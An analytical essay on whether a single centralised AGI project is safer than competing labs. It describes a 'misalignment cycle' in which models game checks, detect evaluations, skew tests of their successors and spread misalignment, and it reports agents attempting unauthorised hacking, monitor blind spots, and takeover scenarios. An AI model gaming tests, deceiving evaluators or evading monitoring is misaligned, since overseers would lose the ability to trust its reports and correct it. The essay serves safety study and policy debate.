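A project can end up with a model that works against it even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a lab trains a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. The developers hope it will learn to write good programs, but it might instead learn to get programs past the checks. As long as honest work is the easiest way to pass, nobody can tell which it has learned. The difference shows when the agent gets a task where cheating is easier, which may not happen until it has been at work for months. An investigator who searches the logs for a suspicious instruction, as one would for a planted loyalty, will find nothing because no one ordered the cheating.

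Most faults of this kind are nuisances. They become much more serious when the agent's job is to build and test the next model.

### The misalignment cycle

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has given the fullest account of how this could go wrong. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to the agents that a company runs internally. They argue that it could start a "misalignment cycle", which can be broken into steps:

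1. A lab trains a model that acquires a goal its developers did not intend.
2. The model passes its tests, because they miss the situations in which the goal matters or because the model recognises a test and behaves well.
3. The lab sets the model to work on its successor, with much the same access as an employee.
4. Through this work it makes the successor misaligned too, much as a secretly loyal model could pass on its loyalty.
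5. It also helps to test the successor, and skews the results, so the developers trust the successor more than they should.
6. The successor, which is more capable, takes over the research, and the cycle repeats from the third step.

Some arithmetic shows why inheritance matters so much. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound model produces a misaligned successor 5 per cent of the time, while a misaligned model does so 90 per cent of the time. If the first generation has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, the probability for each later one is

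pₙ₊₁ = 0.9pₙ + 0.05(1 − pₙ).

The chance that the model is misaligned reaches about 19 per cent by the fifth generation and eventually levels off at one in three, even though new faults become no more common. If somebody outside the loop caught and fixed half of the inherited faults, so that a misaligned model produced a misaligned successor only 45 per cent of the time, the chance would level off at about 8 per cent. A project can survive an occasional fault if it reliably catches the fault before the next generation.

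Anthropic has given a similar warning about models that build their successors without human help. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company fears that occasional faults could compound from one model to the next, becoming more common and less well understood until nobody could control the models.

Nobody has observed the full cycle. Pistillo and colleagues point to agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies in 2026, and to an earlier finding that agents inside the labs plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small deployments without permission. The hacking attempts show that internal agents sometimes do things their developers would forbid, but neither piece of evidence shows a model shaping its successor's goals.

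The fourth step is the least certain, because a model that has merely learned to chase high scores has no obvious reason to make its successor do the same, whereas a human conspirator wants the next model to serve the same person. But the fourth step doesn't require a plan. If a model scoring its successor's work accepts answers that only look right, it will teach the successor to produce more of them. Careless grading could therefore do some of the damage that the paper attributes to sabotage, though it would be less likely to produce a coherent hidden aim.

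### How much of the research labs have delegated

Pistillo and colleagues divide handoff into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. Labs have delegated most of the work itself. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

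Such figures measure volume, and an agent can write a lot of code without deciding anything. Anthropic therefore also grades tasks by who directs them. At the level it calls "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At "AI leads", they do most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite company figures that put more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development at "AI collaborates" or above. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

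The 26 per cent figure is an estimate that relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still approve the results of work that Claude leads, and Anthropic reports that Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. This calls for caution about Pistillo and colleagues' interpretation of the figure, which is that labs are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. They acknowledge elsewhere that people still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Deciding is the least delegated of the three parts, although the companies expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028.

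The agents' judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that Anthropic tracks the move from collaborating to leading because an AI that leads makes more consequential choices, including the direction of the research. A misaligned model with that much discretion could neglect safety research even if all the code it wrote were correct.

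### How little of it people check

Human review has not kept up. OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitoring escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its coding agents' sessions for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these numbers that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. The calculation covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

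Reviewing only 50 transcripts might be enough if the monitors read nearly everything and pass on the worst cases. That depends on what the monitors miss, and they may share the blind spots of the agents they watch because they are AI models too. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting faults in real records of agents' work and counting how many the monitors missed. Nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors pass on, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated that stage.

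People could not simply read more, either. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents produce much more text in research. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, the agents generated text that would take one person at least 3,500 years to read full-time. Nobody needed to read it all, because a computer could verify the resulting proof. No comparable program can verify that a new model has the goals its developers intended, so the unread text matters much more for alignment.

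People can also be slow to act on what they see. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A burst of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear at Anthropic's usual rate, though the company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

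Human approval at the end of the process may not add much either. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it unaided. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that human approval always reflects independent judgement.

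### How much a passed test shows

All of this would matter less if a lab could be sure that the model it put in charge was aligned. But Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at hiding misalignment, and increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour. In a recent case, standard alignment tests could not distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". The production models' good results were therefore weak evidence that they were aligned, though this is not evidence that they were misaligned.

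A pass is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would often pass too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers think their new model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass their tests 95 per cent of the time.

| If a misaligned model would pass | Chance that a model which passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | about 3% |
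| 80% of the time | about 17% |
| 95% of the time | 20% |

In the last row, the developers learn nothing from the tests, because aligned and misaligned models pass equally often. They might not know which row describes their tests. To find out, they would need to run the tests on misaligned models, and a model deliberately misaligned for research may differ from one that became misaligned by accident.

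Tests still catch faults that a model does not hide, including incompetence and many kinds of cheating. They are weakest against a capable model that can detect when it is being tested, and the cycle described above would make each generation more capable.

### What is lost when there is only one project

Each of these problems could arise at any of today's labs. A monopoly would make them harder to notice, partly because outsiders would have nothing to compare its results with. Between August and October 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate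 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models, which would have been impossible if there had been only one lab.

Outsiders can also disagree with a lab's account of itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

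METR's access had limits even with several labs in business. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through. A project with no rivals could not justify redactions by the risk of helping competitors, so it might publish more, but a government project would probably keep the same material secret for national security reasons.

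Researchers without such access may not see the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Competition pushes labs to release their best models sooner, whereas a sole project could keep its best model in-house for years, and only its staff would come across the model's faults.

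Embedding evaluators in the project would help. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A single project could do the same, but it would have trouble finding people who were both expert and independent. Most people who know how to build the most capable models have worked at a lab that builds them, and if there were only one such lab, they would all have worked there.

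A monopoly also makes it easier for a mistaken assumption to survive. Suppose everyone in the project believes that a certain kind of training removes deception, when in fact it only teaches the model to deceive more carefully. The project's tests would agree with the belief if the same people designed both. A rival that had trained its models differently might get different results, and somebody would have to explain why. (This works only if the rival doesn't share the assumption, and labs copy one another a good deal.)

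A single project could try to create such disagreement internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends giving each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work. That would preserve some variety of method, but the teams would probably study the same models and depend on the same leaders for chips and money. A team that found that the project's main approach didn't work would have to persuade those leaders, whereas a rival lab could just publish the result.

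The only project also could not lose customers to a competitor if its model misbehaved. Forethought points out that rivalry can push labs to publish safety research and make safer systems in order to look more responsible, provided that customers want safety and can recognise it. Customers can recognise a model that deletes their files, but they would still buy one that does excellent work while hiding its aims. Competition therefore does more to expose unreliable products than deeply misaligned ones, although investigating minor failures sometimes leads engineers to a more serious fault.

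### More time without rivals

Competition is also part of why labs delegate so fast. Once agents do most of the work, the people who check it become the slowest part of the process. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human, and a lab that accepts this delay can fall behind one that doesn't. 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

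A project with no rivals could spend an extra year testing a model before letting it work on a successor, or stop altogether if the results looked bad, without being overtaken. Either would interrupt the misalignment cycle at its third step, before a fault could spread. A supporter of centralisation may value this more than having any number of competitors look for faults in models they all rushed to build.

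Extra time is useful only if the project does something better with it than repeat the same tests, since a model that recognises an evaluation once can recognise it again months later. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralisation is desirable, suggests that a state project should track how hard alignment is proving to be. It is encouraging if methods for reducing deception keep working as models grow, but if they stop working, the project should be ready to give up on building AGI quickly. Developing this evidence takes years, which a lab in a close race may not have.

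It is less clear whether a single project would take the time. Forethought notes that teams inside it could race one another, and that a Western project would still have to worry about China. If a government had created the project to reach AGI first, its leaders might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Labs could also gain time without merging. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and Wheatley describes the company's measurements of AI-led research, oversight and computing power as a way to help carry it out. If rivals could agree on a slower pace and verify it, they would have more time for testing and could still compare their results.

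## How far behind a fallback can be and still help

Another lab's results may reveal that the leading project has failed, but this helps only if somebody can act on it before the damage is permanent. A rescue from outside works only if

time to detect the failure + time to decide + time to build up a replacement < time until the damage is irreversible.

The time available to deploy a replacement starts running when the project fails, so every month in which nobody notices the failure is lost. A replacement is any system good enough for the task needed, which might be taking over the failed model's work, finding what it has altered or defending other systems against it.

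Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage becomes irreversible after six months, and that outsiders need two months to notice the failure and one to decide what to do. A rival that is already running then needs a month to adapt and deploy its model, while one that disbanded when the projects merged needs nine months to start again.

| | Rival already running | Rival disbanded |
|---|---|---|
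| Detect | 2 months | 2 months |
| Decide | 1 month | 1 month |
| Build up | 1 month | 9 months |
| Total | 4 months | 12 months |
| Time available | 6 months | 6 months |

The running rival finishes with two months to spare, and would still succeed if detection took less than four months. The disbanded rival finishes six months too late. Better monitoring could not make it finish in time, because rebuilding alone takes more than six months.

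Officials may not need a replacement if they can cut off the project's electricity. They would then need only the three months for detecting and deciding. But this works only if they still control the machines and the failed model has not copied itself elsewhere. It is also hard to switch off a system that hospitals, banks and the army depend on when there is no replacement.

### How large the leads are now

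The time it takes to build up a replacement depends partly on how far behind it starts. The best-documented gap is between closed models, which developers keep on their own machines, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models are a kind of minimum fallback, since anyone with enough chips can run them without the developer's permission.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so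 this fallback would be weakest if a failure came shortly before the next release.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where a fallback might have to defend networks against the failed model. In October the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It is not clear whether open models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general capability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On cybersecurity, however, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

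The leading companies are closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 in October, and Google's scored 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on its release in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that a four-month lag corresponded to about 8 points, so a five-point lead would correspond to roughly two and a half months. The conversion is crude because the pace of improvement changes.

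There may not be a single leader. On release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A lab that is behind overall might therefore be ahead in the skill that a rescue needs. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above both models on a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

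### Why public comparisons can mislead

These measurements cover models that the public can use, but the labs often have newer ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in January 2026 that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies now publicly acknowledge that the agents they run internally are the real frontier of AI capabilities. If each lab holds its models back for a while, then

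real gap = public gap + the leader's delay − the rival's delay.

Suppose the public gap is three months, but the leader waits six months before releasing a model and the rival waits one. The real gap is then eight months. The real gap can also be smaller than the public one if the runner-up is more secretive than the leader.

Outsiders rarely know either delay. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, but those dates don't show how long its own staff had been using the model. The evidence that would settle this is what a leader most wants to hide from competitors, and Anthropic gave that concern as its reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment. A rival and the government counting on it could therefore both be unaware that the rival is too far behind to help.

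The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?* (2026), compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. One likely explanation is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on published questions. A fallback would face a problem nobody had seen before, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

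### How automated research could widen a lead

A three-month lead is worth more when AI progresses faster. If AI took over a lab's research and sped it up tenfold, a rival three months behind would trail by as much progress as the lab used to make in thirty months.

If the rival speeds up just as much three months later, it still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. But the difference in capability at any moment is ten times larger than before, and the leader has three months to use that advantage. If the rival manages only five times the old pace, it needs six months to cover what the leader covered in three, and it keeps falling further behind.

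A small difference in automation can produce a large difference in research speed. Pistillo and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a job speeds up when only part of it does. If AI does a fraction p of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole process runs 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 80 per cent multiplies it by five, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten. A lab that reaches 90 per cent while its rival is still at 80 per cent is therefore twice as fast as the rival. Anthropic has written that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

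The factor of ten is an illustration, but some researchers consider it realistic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which it calls an intelligence explosion. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and because AI systems can be copied, automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

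How much those extra researchers achieve depends on the returns to research effort, which the paper calls r. If r is above 1, each gain in research capacity leads to a bigger one and progress accelerates, but if it is below 1, the gains shrink. The paper's central estimates are roughly 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research, according to *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. If returns like these continued after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks.

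Other models are less encouraging for the leader. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He finds that AI would have to do more kinds of research task and get more done with each unit of computing power. In his model, fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Recent data suggest that capability is improving fast enough, while efficiency is borderline. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations.

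In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how long the feedback loop takes to produce each new generation of AI. He shows that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is a demanding condition if each generation needs a long training run. But a leader can leave its rivals behind with much less than infinite growth, and Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever running away.

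Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that higher output pays for more research, which creates another feedback loop. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up some of the income that could fund this research, which limits how long it can afford to hide a lead. A government-funded project would not have this limit.

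The acceleration observed so far is much smaller. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace, which a good competitor could probably make up. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether progress will speed up or level off, and warned that an extreme case may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

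Faster research may also bring forward the point at which the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose the failed project in the six-month example needed that time to develop the models that would make it unstoppable. At ten times the pace it would need about 18 days, far less than the four months that even the running rival needs. AI might help the rival adapt its model faster, and perhaps help investigators too. It would shorten the month spent deciding by less, because ministers and judges have to be persuaded, and they should be slow to seize a company on the word of a competitor's AI.

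### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how the first project to build AGI could turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage:

1. The project decides what its AI is aligned to. If alignment works, those who run the project control the AI and the successors it builds.
2. With a large enough intelligence explosion, AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
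3. Unless other actors check it quickly, the project then has such an advantage over the rest of the world that it could dominate it completely.
4. It can use this advantage to automate almost the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other powers and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.

After the fourth step, there is no fallback left to wait for. A misaligned superintelligence could presumably do the same for itself. Forethought calls the details speculative, but thinks nobody can rule out an explosion fast, long and concentrated enough to produce this result. It uses "concentrated" to mean that the project can manage without third parties. If the project still needs another company's chips, for example, that company has a way to stop it.

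Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first is enough. AI may improve so gradually that no single step is decisive. In their example, a project at capability level 30 might dominate competitors at level 15, but a competitor only slightly behind could still resist. They give several reasons to think such a large lead would be difficult to gain.

Physical bottlenecks could give a fallback more time to catch up. Military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been slow, so a better model may not quickly produce a better army. If a failed project needs two years to build factories, even a disbanded rival might recover in time. This is a good argument about conquest by force, but it is less reassuring about a subverted model that the army and civil service have already installed, because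 whoever controls that model doesn't need to build anything.

Catching up may also be easier than leading. More chips and data bring diminishing returns, which slow the leader, and competitors can learn from what it has done. They can distil its model, which means training their own on its answers, or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the major labs could not currently stop a determined state from stealing their weights. They add that better algorithms might avoid the diminishing returns and let a leader pull away.

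Imitation is less useful for rescuing a failed project than for competing with a healthy one. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, which a project that keeps its best model in-house does not sell. Stealing the model avoids this problem, but the copy would have the same flaws as the original. It therefore should not be put in charge of repairs, though it would be valuable to investigators, who could examine it without the project's permission.

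A government might also make the leader share. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company and take it over. A government's own project has no more powerful authority above it at home. Other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking parts until they received the weights. These threats would be weaker against a coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain. Adding countries to a project therefore gives more of them a say in it but leaves fewer outside it that are able to resist it.

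Sabotage or missile strikes on data centres are the last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states facing permanent subordination to consider both, and think either could halt development at a site almost immediately. That might push back the deadline, but it would not supply a replacement and could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Rebuilding a disbanded project

The nine months in the example have to cover everything a centralised project took from its former rivals, starting with their computing power. Forethought notes that pooling all Western chips could speed up the single project, though bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. An American project that took over all domestic chips would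 therefore leave about 28 per cent for everyone else.

A court or legislature could order the project to hand some data centres back, which might take only weeks because the buildings and chips already exist. It would take much longer if the people or the model in control of the project resisted. Keeping the old hardware in reserve would help less each year. Companies are adding about 2.5 times as much new capacity each year as the year before. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the hardware of a rival with a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the time of a merger would make up about 3 per cent of the total two years later.

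A good fallback model also needs enough computing capacity to serve everyone who needs it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. A company that suddenly had to replace the leading model throughout a country would face a much bigger rush. Publishing the weights, as Moonshot plans to do, could help because other organisations could then run the model on their own chips.

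Staff can change employers faster than anyone can build a data centre. But a team rebuilding after a failure would face the same shortage of independent experts that outside evaluators face, and some of the failed project's staff might be responsible for the failure. People who had left the field would be easier to trust, but their knowledge would be out of date. A new team would also need time to assemble the training software, data and routines that an established lab already has.

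The rebuilders would also need permission. Parliament might have to suspend the law that reserved training for one project. If a treaty reserved it instead, as in one proposal modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, several governments would have to agree. The failed project could lobby against this, and would have a strong case if nobody had yet publicly proved that it had failed.

These tasks could take nine months, again with invented numbers: one to get permission, three to assemble chips and staff at the same time, three to train a model and two to test it. Nobody has yet dismantled a leading AI developer and then needed to rebuild it, so there is no real case for comparison. A recent open-weight model would save much of the training time, unless the merger had also put an end to such models. Without one, a lab that closed two years ago would have to begin with two-year-old methods.

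A rival can also be partly active. Suppose it has lost the right to train frontier models but keeps its staff, some chips and an older model in service, and so needs four months to build up instead of nine. With two months to detect the failure and one to decide, it would take seven months and miss the six-month deadline by a month. If somebody noticed the failure within two weeks, it would meet the deadline. Better monitoring therefore helps much more when an organisation is still ready to respond.

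### When several projects amount to one

A lagging model can still do some useful work. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model, is six or seven months behind on cybersecurity. When Epoch AI's researchers gave it security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users, it used them to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. A defender could use the same skill to find out which vulnerabilities most urgently need fixing. The difficulty of such a task does not depend on how good the leader's model is, but catching a stronger model in a lie or keeping it out of a network gets harder as the leader improves. A rival that could do either this year might not be able to next year.

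For these contests, the number of projects can be misleading. A country might have five separately licensed labs, each with its own staff, chips and weights. One might have secretly automated its research and be moving at ten times the old pace, while the other four are three months behind and still work at the old speed. If the leader's model turns out to be misaligned, the other four may be no more able to stop it than if a merger had closed them.

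The evidence from late 2026 does not fit such a country. The top companies appear to be within about three months of each other on public scores, and the best estimate of the acceleration at one of them is about twofold. If their unreleased models are equally close, a competitor's model could probably replace the leader's in time to deal with most failures that somebody notices.

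## Whether more projects raise or lower the chance of catastrophe

A competitor that has kept up with the leader can avert a catastrophe only if its own model is sound. Each extra project might do this, but it might also build something disastrous itself. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on a single Western project, argued with some of their readers about which effect is larger. They did not settle the question, but we can see from their exchange what the answer depends on.

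### Drawing from an urn

People who argue for fewer projects use an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that a civilisation that keeps inventing will reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it gets much better at policing its members and coordinating its governments.

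In the version about AI, each ball is a powerful AI system, either aligned or misaligned. Better alignment research lowers the share of misaligned balls, but more projects mean more draws. If one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe that an aligned one cannot undo, the safest policy is to draw as rarely as possible. A single project could inspect each new system, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when it was confident of the result. This argument doesn't depend on racing, because even projects that ignored one another would draw more balls between them than one project would.

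People who favour having several projects reply that each one is also another attempt at alignment. They worry less about a misaligned system that exists alongside powerful aligned ones than about one that exists alone. If five projects try and two succeed, the two aligned systems can help deal with the three misaligned ones. A single project with a 40 per cent chance of success leaves a 60 per cent chance of having no aligned system.

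A sound project might help in three ways without fighting other projects. It could find and share an alignment method that works for very capable models. It could show by experiment that standard training produces models that seek power, giving every other lab and regulator a reason to change their approach. Or it could prove that careful development is commercially viable, so that other labs could no longer say it was impossible. One sceptic thought that a shared alignment method would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but gave the experimental evidence only 30 per cent and the example of good practice 20 per cent. Sharing a method would also mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, which companies rarely do.

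The White House accord is a partial test of the idea that evidence from a few labs will influence the rest. It came about in roughly this way, after three labs disclosed incidents, but the companies kept releasing more capable models.

### When extra projects help

A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance that any one project fails, and assume for now that n projects fail independently. Let q be the chance that a mixed outcome, in which some projects fail and others don't, ends in catastrophe. If every project fails, catastrophe is certain, and if none does, there is no catastrophe. The total risk is then

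pⁿ + q(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ).

The term pⁿ is the chance that all the projects fail, and the expression in brackets is the chance that only some do. People who think one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe believe q is close to 1, while people who think one good project can prevent it believe q is close to 0.

With an illustrative p of 0.2, a single project fails 20 per cent of the time. With three projects, at least one fails 48.8 per cent of the time, but all three fail only 0.8 per cent of the time. The difference, 48 per cent, is the chance that some projects fail and others don't, so the total risk depends almost entirely on q. This table gives the total risk for different numbers of projects.

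| Projects | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 14% | 23% | 36% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% | 30% | 49% |
| 6 | 7% | 22% | 44% | 74% |

Two projects are safer than one only if q is below 1/2, whatever p is. Three are safer than one only if q is below (1 + p)/3, which is 0.4 when p is 0.2. When q is 0.3, two projects are safer than one, but six are more dangerous than one. Someone can therefore consistently want the leading lab to have a rival and want fewer labs than there are now.

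The result also depends on how likely a project is to fail. If failures are very rare, n projects are safer than one only if q is below about 1/n, because extra projects mostly add chances for something to go wrong. If failure is almost certain, n projects are safer even if q is as high as about 1 − 1/n, because extra projects mostly add chances for something to go right. In the example with a 2 in 5 chance of success (p = 0.6), five independent projects are safer than one if q is below about 0.57. On this arithmetic, someone who is pessimistic about alignment has more reason than an optimist to want several projects, provided that a good one can still help after a bad one.

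That proviso is easy to forget because the formula uses one value of q for every mixed outcome. With three projects and a p of 0.2, four in five mixed outcomes consist of two sound projects and one failure. With two projects, every mixed outcome has one of each. If the sound projects worked together, q might be lower with three projects than with two, and a third project would help more than the table suggests. But if the project that fails is far ahead of the rest, two sound rivals may be little better than one.

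Competition can also raise p. Suppose racing makes each of three projects fail 30 per cent of the time, while a single project would still fail 20 per cent of the time. Three projects are then safer than one only if q is below about 0.27, rather than 0.4. Projects that share a flaw would also fail together more often than the formula assumes, which weakens the case for having several.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

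Supporters of fewer projects generally think that a group trying to destroy humanity would be more likely to succeed than a group with similar resources trying to protect it, which would make q high. Unlike people, AI systems can be restored from a copy after they are destroyed. People also care intensely about their own lives and their families, so a misaligned system might gain control by threatening a few people rather than killing everyone. Assassins have killed four American presidents in office despite the protection around them. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons may make attack easier still.

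These are mostly intuitions, and the examples do not all show the same thing. An assassin can kill a president without coming close to controlling the country. Killing everyone with today's technology would be very hard, though an attacker using extortion would not need to do so.

The balance also varies with the kind of attack. If a misaligned model designs a very contagious pathogen and somebody releases it, four sound projects could help develop a vaccine, but many people might die before it was ready. If the model tries to break into banks and power stations, sound projects could find and repair the weaknesses first. They might also expose a propaganda campaign or refuse to run a subverted army's equipment. A single value of q does not capture the possibility that a project useful against one threat may be useless against another.

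Supporters of several projects think one good project can do a great deal at current levels of capability, but some accept that this could reverse once AI systems can design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the safest number of projects might fall as the technology improves. That might be a reason to decide in advance who could stop further training, and on what evidence, but it would not by itself be a reason to merge the labs years beforehand.

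Some defences could work even if attack is generally easier than defence. A government could destroy or seize advanced chips, decide who may use them, or agree with other governments to ban the most dangerous training. All of these require central control over AI development. A sound project might therefore protect the world from an unsound one mainly by persuading a government to shut down the other projects, or by helping it do so. That would still protect the world, but it could leave the sound project with no rivals.

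### The strategy-stealing assumption

There is a more general argument that defenders could keep up. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one. The humans would gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", his term for influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

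The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, where an extra move never hurts, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. Christiano's version is looser, because it applies to the future rather than to a board game, and the players do not start with identical positions.

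Christiano begins with a case where humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep about 99 per cent of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher.

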